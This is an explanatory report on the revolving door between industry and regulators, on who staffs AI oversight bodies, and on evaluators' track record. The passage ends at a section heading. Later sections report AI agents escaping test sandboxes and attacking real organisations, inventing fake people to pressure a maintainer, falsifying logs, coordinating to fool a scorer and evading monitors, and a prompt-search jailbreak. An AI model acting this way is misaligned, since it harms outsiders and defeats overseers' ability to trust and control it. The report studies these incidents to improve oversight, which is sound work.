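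Examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to approve applications from a firm that later hired them. The average approval rate was 63%. The 8.5-point figure adjusts for examiners who are generous to everyone and firms whose applications usually succeed, so it reflects unusual generosity by a particular examiner towards a particular firm.

An examiner might simply come to admire a firm's work, approve more of it and later apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann have several answers to this:

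- Examiners were also more generous to other firms near their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points within the same postal district. They may have hoped to work in that area without knowing which firm would have a vacancy.
- They favoured firms near their old university, but only if they later left for a law firm. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.
- The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
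- Later patents cited the favoured ones 21–27% less often, which suggests that the applications were weaker than usual.

An examiner's honest opinion of a firm shouldn't depend on the job market, so the third result is hard to explain by what examiners believe. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it stresses that its findings don't prove anybody made a deal. It also cannot show whether the prospect of a law-firm job made examiners work harder overall, which might offset some of the favouritism.

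The evidence from securities regulation mostly points the other way. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) examined 284 civil cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought between 1990 and 2007 over misleading accounts. They traced the careers of the 336 SEC lawyers involved, about 31% of whom left for private law firms. They measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

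As a group, the lawyers who left for private firms differed from their colleagues only in winning larger damages. Differences were clearest among those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had won 28% more in damages than those who joined a firm of middling specialisation. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also about 7% more likely in their cases. The results hardly changed when deHaan and colleagues allowed for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, to address the possibility that specialist firms just hired the best lawyers.

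There were some signs of favours. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff.

The study's largest gap is the cases that never reached court, since the SEC doesn't publish whom it investigated but took no action against. A lawyer could be tough in public cases and quietly drop others. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before investigations led to litigation. An article in ProMarket also challenges the display-of-skill hypothesis. Lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders use skills similar to the SEC's and can earn a great deal, yet SEC lawyers do not move to the leading firms that do this work. If the market rewarded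 only skill in pursuing companies, some probably would.

The two studies may disagree because the employers want different things. A patent firm sees every decision an examiner makes on its own applications and gains from each approval. A firm that defends clients against the SEC can learn how good a government lawyer is by watching that lawyer win a case against another firm's client. Credit-rating agencies, private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay, show both patterns. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research in which analysts gave slightly higher ratings to firms they later joined, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. In one of these studies, by Elisabeth Kempf, the analysts who later took such jobs were also more accurate overall.

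There is little evidence that bank regulators go easy on banks in return for jobs. In 2014, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators through published CVs. More regulators left for the private sector during economic booms, and also in periods when regulators were punishing banks more often. If banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency, more should have left when enforcement was weak. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi suggested that people join a regulator partly to learn the rules and later sell that knowledge. But they compared places and periods, not individual decisions, and a wave of penalties would make banks want former regulators whether or not they had been strict.

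The same researchers, with Sumit Agarwal, also studied banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Who examined a bank clearly mattered, but the researchers thought this was mainly because state officials were concerned for the local economy and had fewer resources. They found no evidence that the revolving door explained the difference.

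Shive and Forster (2017) studied financial firms that hired people from their regulators. The firms' measures of risk fell after the hire, which is consistent with firms hiring for expertise in managing risk. But firms may have hired a former regulator because they had already decided to become more cautious. The result also concerns what firms did after the hire, so it provides little evidence about how the regulator treated them before.

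In *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Eckstein, Granov and Shillo warn against treating all such moves alike. They report that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives of America's largest listed companies had come from government. Of these, 65 came from the Federal Reserve, and few or none from the aviation and environmental regulators. Only 128 of the 495 had moved within the same sector. These figures don't measure any effect on decisions, and they leave out junior staff like the patent examiners.

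### Which of these findings concern beliefs?

Most research on the revolving door is about incentives. A patent examiner who approves a weak application from a prospective employer may know it is weak, and would presumably reject it if no job were in prospect. The studies of IMF staff are more informative about beliefs, but they infer those beliefs from people's degrees, careers or earlier decisions. None of them involved asking officials what they thought about a hazard before anybody knew how it would turn out.

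The SEC study by deHaan and colleagues includes a small comparison of lawyers by earlier career. In the 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case where that career was known, lawyers who had come from private law firms were neither more lenient nor tougher than the rest. This is mildly reassuring, but a sample of that size could miss a moderate effect, and these lawyers had worked for law firms rather than for the companies the SEC was suing. They were also prosecuting a kind of fraud that everybody in the profession already recognised.

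Findings about enforcement staff may not apply to senior officials. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and proposed another way industry could capture the agency. Eckstein and his co-authors summarise Cox and Thomas's concern as the cultural biases that division heads may bring with them. A division head influences which problems the agency looks for, so a study of the cases it has brought would not reveal the effect of those biases.

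Comparing officials with their colleagues also misses any blind spot they all share, because it can detect only the ways they differ. If every mission chief overlooks the same danger in a country's banks, replacing one with another changes nothing, so the estimated effect of the individual is zero, just as it would be if a rule had told them all what to write. Before 2008, sending a different IMF economist to Washington might have made no difference for this reason. When a study finds that individuals hardly matter, the institution may have good rules, or it may have hired people who all make the same mistake. To tell these apart, researchers need outside judges to examine the same cases, or a moment like the one Clark and Zucker studied, when some staff began to notice what others still left out.

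## Who works for the bodies that oversee AI, and where did they come from?

Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold some of the top scientific posts at Britain's AI Security Institute. Elsewhere, career officials, lawyers, investors and university researchers do much of the oversight work. The sceptic's premise that competent overseers come largely from the industry therefore fits some posts better than others. It is hard to say how much better, because governments publish the careers of leaders but very little about other staff.

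### Britain's institute

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute said that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI until 2023, when she left to become the institute's chief technology officer, as Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. She gave up that post in September 2026. She is now the institute's vice-chair and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

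The institute's managers have different backgrounds. Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026 (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). He had been a Conservative political adviser, digital director of the campaign to leave the EU, and founder of a household-bills company. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he also advised Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, on AI and led the effort to set up the institute. The chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, is a civil servant who worked on the government's COVID-19 response and on housing Ukrainian refugees. De Zoete's predecessor, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and has returned there.

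The institute has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and non-profits, but doesn't say how many came from each. Its total staff grew "from dozens to hundreds" in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

Apart from senior leaders, the institute's employees can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". A $2 million offer would be about ten times the institute's maximum. A gap that large probably deters people who care mostly about money, so those who join may worry about AI more than most engineers do, or may want experience they can sell later. The phrase "tour of duty" suggests that at least some expect to leave.

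The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to remove a conflict of interest. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion. Each pound of his stake could have grown to as much as £225 had he kept it, before allowing for new shares issued since.

Some of the institute's people also advise or work with other bodies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on its advisory board, has also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a research review backed by about thirty governments. In 2025 the British and American institutes agreed to exchange staff, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Exchanges spread skill but also make each institute less likely to catch the other's mistakes.

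### American, European and UN bodies

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It was to receive about $10 million in 2026, The Star reports, compared with roughly $88 million a year for the British institute. If it spent all of that on salaries at the British maximum, it could employ about 50 people. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it recruited from industry and universities. Paul Christiano, who became its head of AI safety in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and then founded a non-profit for alignment research, while Rob Reich came from Stanford.

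The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff by 2025, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. Its first director was a long-serving European Commission official. A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts can formally alert the office when it suspects a model poses a serious risk. The EU's AI Act requires these experts to be independent of every company that provides AI systems and to publicly declare their interests.

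In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the United Nations' scientific panel over American objections. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises research but does not carry out inspections.

The EU and UN rules are stricter than anything the British institute has published about its own staff, but they cover only jobs and money. A professor who taught half of a company's safety team could satisfy both and still share the team's assumptions.

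President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. None of its four members has built AI models. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. He was previously a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairman of the investment firm Apollo and a federal prosecutor, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, a lawyer who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence official who was Uber's chief business officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel.

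Kupor helped build the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from its start in 2009, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. After he left for government, the firm helped found a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly AI policy. American law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their own investments, which would include any shares Kupor kept.

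The force coordinates policy and has no power to license or fine developers. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes the report due in early February 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the force will consult AI companies, consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. None of its members is an AI engineer, so it will probably depend heavily on what the companies tell it, unless it hires engineers or borrows them from other agencies.

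### From government to AI companies

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, advised the British prime minister on AI until the end of July 2025, and Leung succeeded him in August. In 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has £800 million of public money for high-risk science. At first he planned to stay on and keep out of decisions involving Anthropic. After criticism he agreed to resign, but he will remain as interim chair for six months. He insisted that nobody had asked him to go.

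In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling objects that Clifford will have months of access to confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. He adds that the former prime minister Rishi Sunak now works with Anthropic, and that Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, has joined OpenAI. Britain recently replaced the committee that vetted such moves with a new system. Darling wants a law that makes policymakers wait before joining companies they were supposed to regulate.

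These moves give companies contacts and knowledge of how government works, which is a good reason for a waiting period. They are weaker evidence about whether the three men gave biased advice while in office. Clifford had stopped advising the prime minister about a year before he joined Anthropic, and research on patent examiners and securities lawyers shows that the prospect of an industry job can make officials either softer or tougher. Some staff also leave for jobs outside industry. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the British institute's strategy, left to run the non-profit Cooperative AI Foundation. Famous people's moves make the news, so a fair estimate of how many staff leave for companies would need to count everyone who left.

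### Is there another pool of experts?

Governments defend hiring from AI companies by saying that few other people have the skills. Four experts at the British institute tested whether a chatbot would explain how to make anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. Generalist officials would have stopped at the refusal and probably called the chatbot safe.

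But the head of that team, Xander Davies, came from Harvard and chose the institute over a job in San Francisco. Universities and intelligence agencies evidently also produce people who can attack a model. The defence is stronger for work such as judging whether a developer's account of its training is complete. Experience training a very large model helps with that, and hardly anyone outside the companies has it.

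Hiring from universities may not bring in independent views. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues describe how companies fund doctoral students, employ professors part-time, and control much of the data and computing power that researchers need. Bova and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies recruit people with the same qualifications and networks, which could lead to groupthink about the risks. This is plausible, but they didn't model or measure it.

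### What research on industry influence has measured

AI seems especially prone to regulatory capture. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which Dickinson summarises, gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. These conditions make capture easier, but whether it has happened still needs to be investigated.

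Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. This is how many of them mentioned each channel:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying officials | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
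| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The counts reflect what people in the field had noticed before late 2024. Seven of the 17 experts mentioned cultural capture. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, the share of all such experts who recognise it could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 64%. An expert can also name a channel of capture without knowing whether it ever changed a decision. Shared blind spots are especially hard to study through interviews, because the people interviewed may have them too.

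Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, tested it on 25 news articles, and then applied it to 75 from Reuters. They found 249 instances in the 100 articles. Most were attempts to shape public debate and research, or to break or stretch existing laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. One of their examples of the revolving door is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser and shareholder at Mistral, a French AI developer.

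Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Reporters write about lobbying, lawsuits and donations because these leave documents and make good stories. They can't easily report that a regulator and a company both failed to think of something. So the 249 instances are good evidence that companies use many methods, but almost no evidence about blind spots. Birhane and colleagues also note that big technology companies sponsor the conference where they presented the work, which suggests that sponsorship doesn't always silence critics.

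One of their examples does concern an outcome. They say that officials and industry weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models at each stage of drafting, until protections for human rights became optional. Comparing the drafts can show that the text got weaker, but it takes more evidence to show that companies caused the change, because governments that wanted faster growth were also asking for simpler rules.

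In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles. Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture an agency through information.

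This is evidence against a simple version of the theory, but it doesn't fully test Wagner's concern that companies overwhelm agencies with paperwork. Comparing comments of equal length removes the effect of volume, and a 300-page submission with few footnotes can still exhaust an agency's staff. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so companies may leave more of the legal work to them. Agenda-setting, the channel that Wei's interviewees mentioned most, also happens largely before an agency asks for comments.

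Comments are also weak evidence of how agencies make decisions. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies sometimes cite a comment only to show a court that they read it.

The studies of patent examiners and IMF mission chiefs came closer to measuring influence on decisions, because different people handled similar cases. A testing institute could do the same by assigning its reports to reviewers at random and recording each reviewer's conclusions.

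### Do overseers worry too much about catastrophe?

Some critics think that people from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers who worry about catastrophe, overrate extreme risks and neglect harm that is already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. When Christiano joined the American institute, some colleagues at its parent agency reportedly objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI catastrophe.

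British critics made a similar complaint in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes The Register's response, "Enjoy your biased, racist AI". But ministers made that decision, so it is poor evidence of what the institute's staff believe. The plans for the renamed institute also included present harms as well as more distant dangers. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament that it would study fraud and child sexual abuse along with weapons and cyberattacks. It has also studied how chatbots change people's political opinions.

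Forecasts would test the charge better. Before each new model comes out, staff could write down the probability that it will complete a particular simulated cyberattack, or that criminals will use it in a particular fraud within a year. If people from the safety community gave a 60% probability to events that happened 30% of the time, they would be overrating those risks. To find risks that staff neglect, an outside group could list the harms reported over a year and check which of them the institute had warned about. Neither test would settle the argument about catastrophe, because someone can forecast small events well and still be wrong about one that has never happened.

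### Are they too close to the developers?

Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that overseers who work closely with AI developers come to accept the race among those developers and overlook the danger created by its pace. For example, a tester who spends every week looking for faults in the next model may never ask whether the company should be building it so soon.

There is some reason to worry about this at Britain's AI Security Institute. It says that working with companies gives it privileged access and lets it support their decisions about safety. It recently announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, where some of its leaders used to work. It has no regulatory power, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that give it access. But its job is to test models, and governments have not asked it to decide how fast companies should build them.

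Overseers who never worked for a developer can also accept the AI race. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", a view he could have reached as an intelligence chief. Replacing every former OpenAI employee in government with someone like him wouldn't make the government more inclined to slow down.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give the same anonymous test results to former company staff and to equally skilled people from elsewhere, and ask whether the developer should delay releasing its model. If the former company staff would recommend delay 30% of the time and the others 50%, the researchers would need about 90 people in each group, each judging one case, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The British institute has too few technical staff for this, but several countries' institutes could run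 the experiment together, or each person could judge many cases.

This charge and the complaint about catastrophe could both be true of the same person. Someone may think advanced AI could kill everyone and therefore want the most careful company to build it first. Critics of extreme-risk research would say this person exaggerates the danger, and critics of the race would say this fear has led the person to help cause it.

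### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

A third group of critics says that safety rules protect leading companies from competition. A safety assessment that costs £5 million takes 0.05% of yearly revenue at a company that earns £10 billion, but 50% at one that earns £10 million. These critics allege a blind spot about the danger of concentrating power in a few firms, which safety staff may overlook because a handful of large developers is easier to monitor than hundreds of small ones.

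Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers. The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models, for example, apply mainly to those trained with very large amounts of computing power, which few small companies can afford. The justifications that Birhane and colleagues found also don't fit the charge well, since companies mostly argued against regulation. But a company can publicly oppose a strict law and still prefer a mild one that its smaller rivals find expensive.

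Before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a central AI regulator would come under pressure from the AI industry and also from lawyers, schools, healthcare providers and media companies whose business AI threatens. If he is right, a regulator might be too strict about AI that competes with established professions, even if none of its staff came from an AI company.

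Economists could test whether a rule protects incumbents by comparing what it costs large and small developers. They could also check whether fewer companies entered the market after it took effect than in similar countries without it. Lobbying records would show who asked for the rule. If entry fell but the rule also prevented serious accidents, lawmakers would still have to decide whether the added safety was worth the lost competition.

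Outsiders can't easily test what overseers believe, because the British institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Even Parliament has had trouble talking to its staff. In September 2026, Liam Byrne complained to de Zoete that his committee of MPs had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for an answer, and was then offered a date when Parliament wasn't sitting (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

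## Have outside evaluators caught what AI developers missed?

Outside evaluators, the institutes, non-profits and firms that test AI models they did not build, have found faults that developers missed. But in summer 2026 two of them ran tests in which AI agents targeted real companies and people, and one of those mistakes was discovered only because a developer checked. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations involved, which had reasons to judge themselves leniently.

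### One contractor, three developers

Evaluators often test a model's hacking skills by building a network for a fictional company, hiding a piece of information in it, and asking the model to break in and retrieve it. Irregular, a security firm, runs such exercises for leading AI developers.

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April, Claude models gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online, and neither company knew. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions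 either.

Anthropic caught an incident that Irregular, an outside evaluator, had missed, and told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website during an exercise, according to OpenAI (2026). Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that Meta's models had also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing them.

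Three developers had the same problem, but they had all hired the same firm, so this is closer to one mistake than three. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which the fictional company happened to share its name with a real web address. That explains OpenAI's incident and the most serious of Anthropic's, but not the other two that Anthropic described, which came from different scenarios. In one of these, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real computers. The unintended internet connection is the better explanation, since it was present every time. Developers that share a supplier can make correlated errors even if their staff have no beliefs in common.

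The incidents were also hard to spot. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Irregular adds that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. But finding out whether the machines were online didn't require reading transcripts, and Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand would have helped.

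### When the internet was on deliberately

In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It chose to let the agents use the internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

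The institute had some warning before it began these runs on 25 July. Four days earlier, OpenAI had made its disclosure and AISI had published its own finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Staff may have thought that an escape from a sealed environment had little to do with runs in an open one. The institute says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

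The immediate mistakes differed. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed, Irregular left one open by accident, and AISI opened one on purpose. But Irregular and AISI seem to have shared an attitude, in that both gave too little thought to the harm that a test meant to measure danger could itself cause. Anthropic writes that an exercise with only fictional targets may appear low-risk. AISI had not thought it clearly necessary to tell models with alignment training to leave outsiders alone. Neither evaluator had monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened or told the agents clearly what they could do online. AISI says its settings had been "common practice in frontier AI evaluations", which suggests that this attitude was widespread.

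The evaluators probably had a blind spot about the test's danger, though a fairly mild one, because they had a sensible reason to allow internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may understate what a model can do. AISI had weighed the benefit of a more realistic test against the risk, but its estimate of the risk went out of date.

The incidents may also resemble each other because the agents were similar. Many agents broke the rules after failing to do the task as set. About 30–40% of the tasks in OpenAI's test could not be completed by the permitted route. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model could not reach its intended target, and AISI had misconfigured some of its instructions, so the exercise appeared to have no legitimate solution. An evaluator with very different beliefs could also have written a faulty task. However, AISI saw the same behaviour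 in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

Most of the people who noticed first were not AI evaluators. Through its general monitoring, AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving the building's systems, and the software maintainer was suspicious of a stranger's code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. Security staff were doing routine work, which is some evidence that people from a neighbouring profession can catch what specialists in a new field have stopped worrying about.

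### What outsiders added to the Hugging Face story

OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Its aim seems to have been less to steal answers than to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, which is a problem for anyone who plans to oversee agents by reading their logs.

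It is impossible to know how much of this OpenAI would have found alone, because its own investigation was still under way, its staff supplied the data, and its report drew partly on the outside evaluators' work. The evaluators did at least give the public an account from people who neither worked for OpenAI nor took payment for the assessment.

OpenAI had a lot of control over what they could learn:

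- **Time.** The original plan was two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, and on the third they received most of the roughly 1,300 they eventually used.
- **Scope.** The two sides agreed on seven questions. These left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how good its own investigation was.
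- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work. The investigators could say at the top whether anything important was missing, and they said that nothing was, except where they had noted it. They also edited the text in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone.

The limit on the investigation's scope matters most for the blind-spot claim. OpenAI said in a conference talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. To find a blind spot, one would need to know whether its staff could have noticed earlier and, if they didn't, what they had assumed. The investigators had agreed not to examine these questions.

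METR has said that independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators at OpenAI read transcripts with small gaps and spoke to nine researchers, but they could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and training was out of scope. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and suggested a law to compel access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

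Independent evaluators can be surprised too. One of the three investigators wrote a personal account in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If someone who studies this kind of danger for a living did not expect the attack, the developer was probably not alone in underrating the danger. Anthropic and AISI have said they intend to have METR review their own incidents. That is reasonable, since few organisations could do the work, but anything METR tends to overlook could then go unnoticed at two developers and a government institute.

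### Two tests that ranked the same models differently

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that an outsider can add something. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Its accompanying safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), said that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had run both models on a simulation of its employees' programming tasks. Out of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

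AISI had tested Astra before its release, in a simulated hacking exercise with the cyber filters off. Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated outsiders in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for an older model, GPT-5.5, Help Net Security reports. The ranking was reversed in OpenAI's simulation, where Sol misbehaved about twice as often as Astra.

Both results can be right, because a model may behave well when fixing ordinary software and badly when told to attack something. But a minister who read only OpenAI's summary would have misunderstood how the model behaves when told to attack. AISI rewrote the instructions to say exactly what was in scope, and Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside that scope. The institute warns that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation, in which case it might act differently elsewhere.

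The attacks in this test closely resembled those in AISI's own July accident, including the fake identities. The institute says that past incidents are a valuable guide for designing tests, and that finding kinds of failure with no precedent remains an "urgent and open technical question". Its success with Astra is good evidence that evaluators can catch a hazard someone has already encountered, but much weaker evidence that they can catch a new one.

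In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. The center's team at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws harmless, but it then combined its knowledge of conventional security and AI agents to show that an attack worked about half the time. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI wanted to advertise the partnership, but it had no reason to invent flaws in its own product.

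Evaluators have also underrated what models can do. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The result slightly overstates the model's ability, because a misconfigured router gave it a better starting position than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI may not have made the same error as AISI. It had said in September that Astra could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, though AISI may have made its prediction before then.

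### When AI models check AI models

The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were often millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Three people could not read them in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents they were investigating had run on that model.

Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. They thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI.

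A model from another company might seem to solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how far different language models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most exam questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that would be expected from accuracy alone:

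similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has ten options. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and they pick the same wrong option about 0.4% of the time, so they should agree on about 64.4% of questions. If they instead agree on 75%, their similarity score is about 0.3, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means they always agree.

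Goel and colleagues had some models mark other models' written answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of about 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate models resemble each other by giving the same correct answers, but the preference remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. They also compared 130 models on public tests and found that, among pairs from different developers, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

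*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion with more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, so changing supplier helps somewhat. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The 2026 experiment in which coding agents from five vendors wrote the same program also found shared failures.

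All of these studies used tasks with known answers, and the two from 2025 tested models that are now old. Judging whether an agent meant to deceive somebody differs from answering an exam question, and models' mistakes might overlap more or less on that task. Still, an overseer who uses a developer's model to judge that developer's agents should expect it to be too lenient about some of the agents' mistakes.

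Developers have the same difficulty. OpenAI uses automated monitoring on Astra whenever the model uses tools, and the system alerts people who can stop the work. But when OpenAI's researchers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. AISI has a team that attacks companies' monitors. The team knows what it tried to sneak past them, so its method depends less on any model's opinion than asking another model whether a monitor's verdicts look right. With that approach, both models might miss the same things.

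### How to measure the overlap

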